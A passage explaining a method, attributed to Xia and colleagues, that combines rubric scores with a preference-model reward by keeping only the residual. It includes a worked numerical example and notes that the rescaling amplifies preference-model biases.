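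The method in the last row tries to avoid counting the same quality twice. If an answer scores well on the rubric for being accurate, the preference model will probably reward its accuracy too. Xia and colleagues therefore predict the preference reward from the rubric dimensions and keep only the difference between the actual reward and the prediction. With one rubric dimension, and both scores rescaled to an average of 0 and a spread of 1, this remainder is

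$$u=\frac{p-\rho s}{\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}$$

where $p$ is the preference reward, $s$ is the rubric score and $\rho$ is the correlation between them. Suppose the correlation is 0.6 and two answers both have a preference reward of 1. If the first also has a rubric score of 1, its remainder is 0.5. If the second has an average rubric score of 0, its remainder is 1.25, because the preference model has found merit that the rubric missed. The algorithm then averages this remainder with the rubric dimensions, after removing the overlap among those as well.

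This gave the best result in the table, 1.5 points above simply adding the two rewards. But the remainder contains everything the rubric doesn't explain, including the preference model's biases. If the Skywork model gives confident answers higher scores and no criterion covers confidence, that bias stays in the remainder in full, and dividing by $\sqrt{1-\rho^2}$ (0.8 in the example) makes it a quarter larger.
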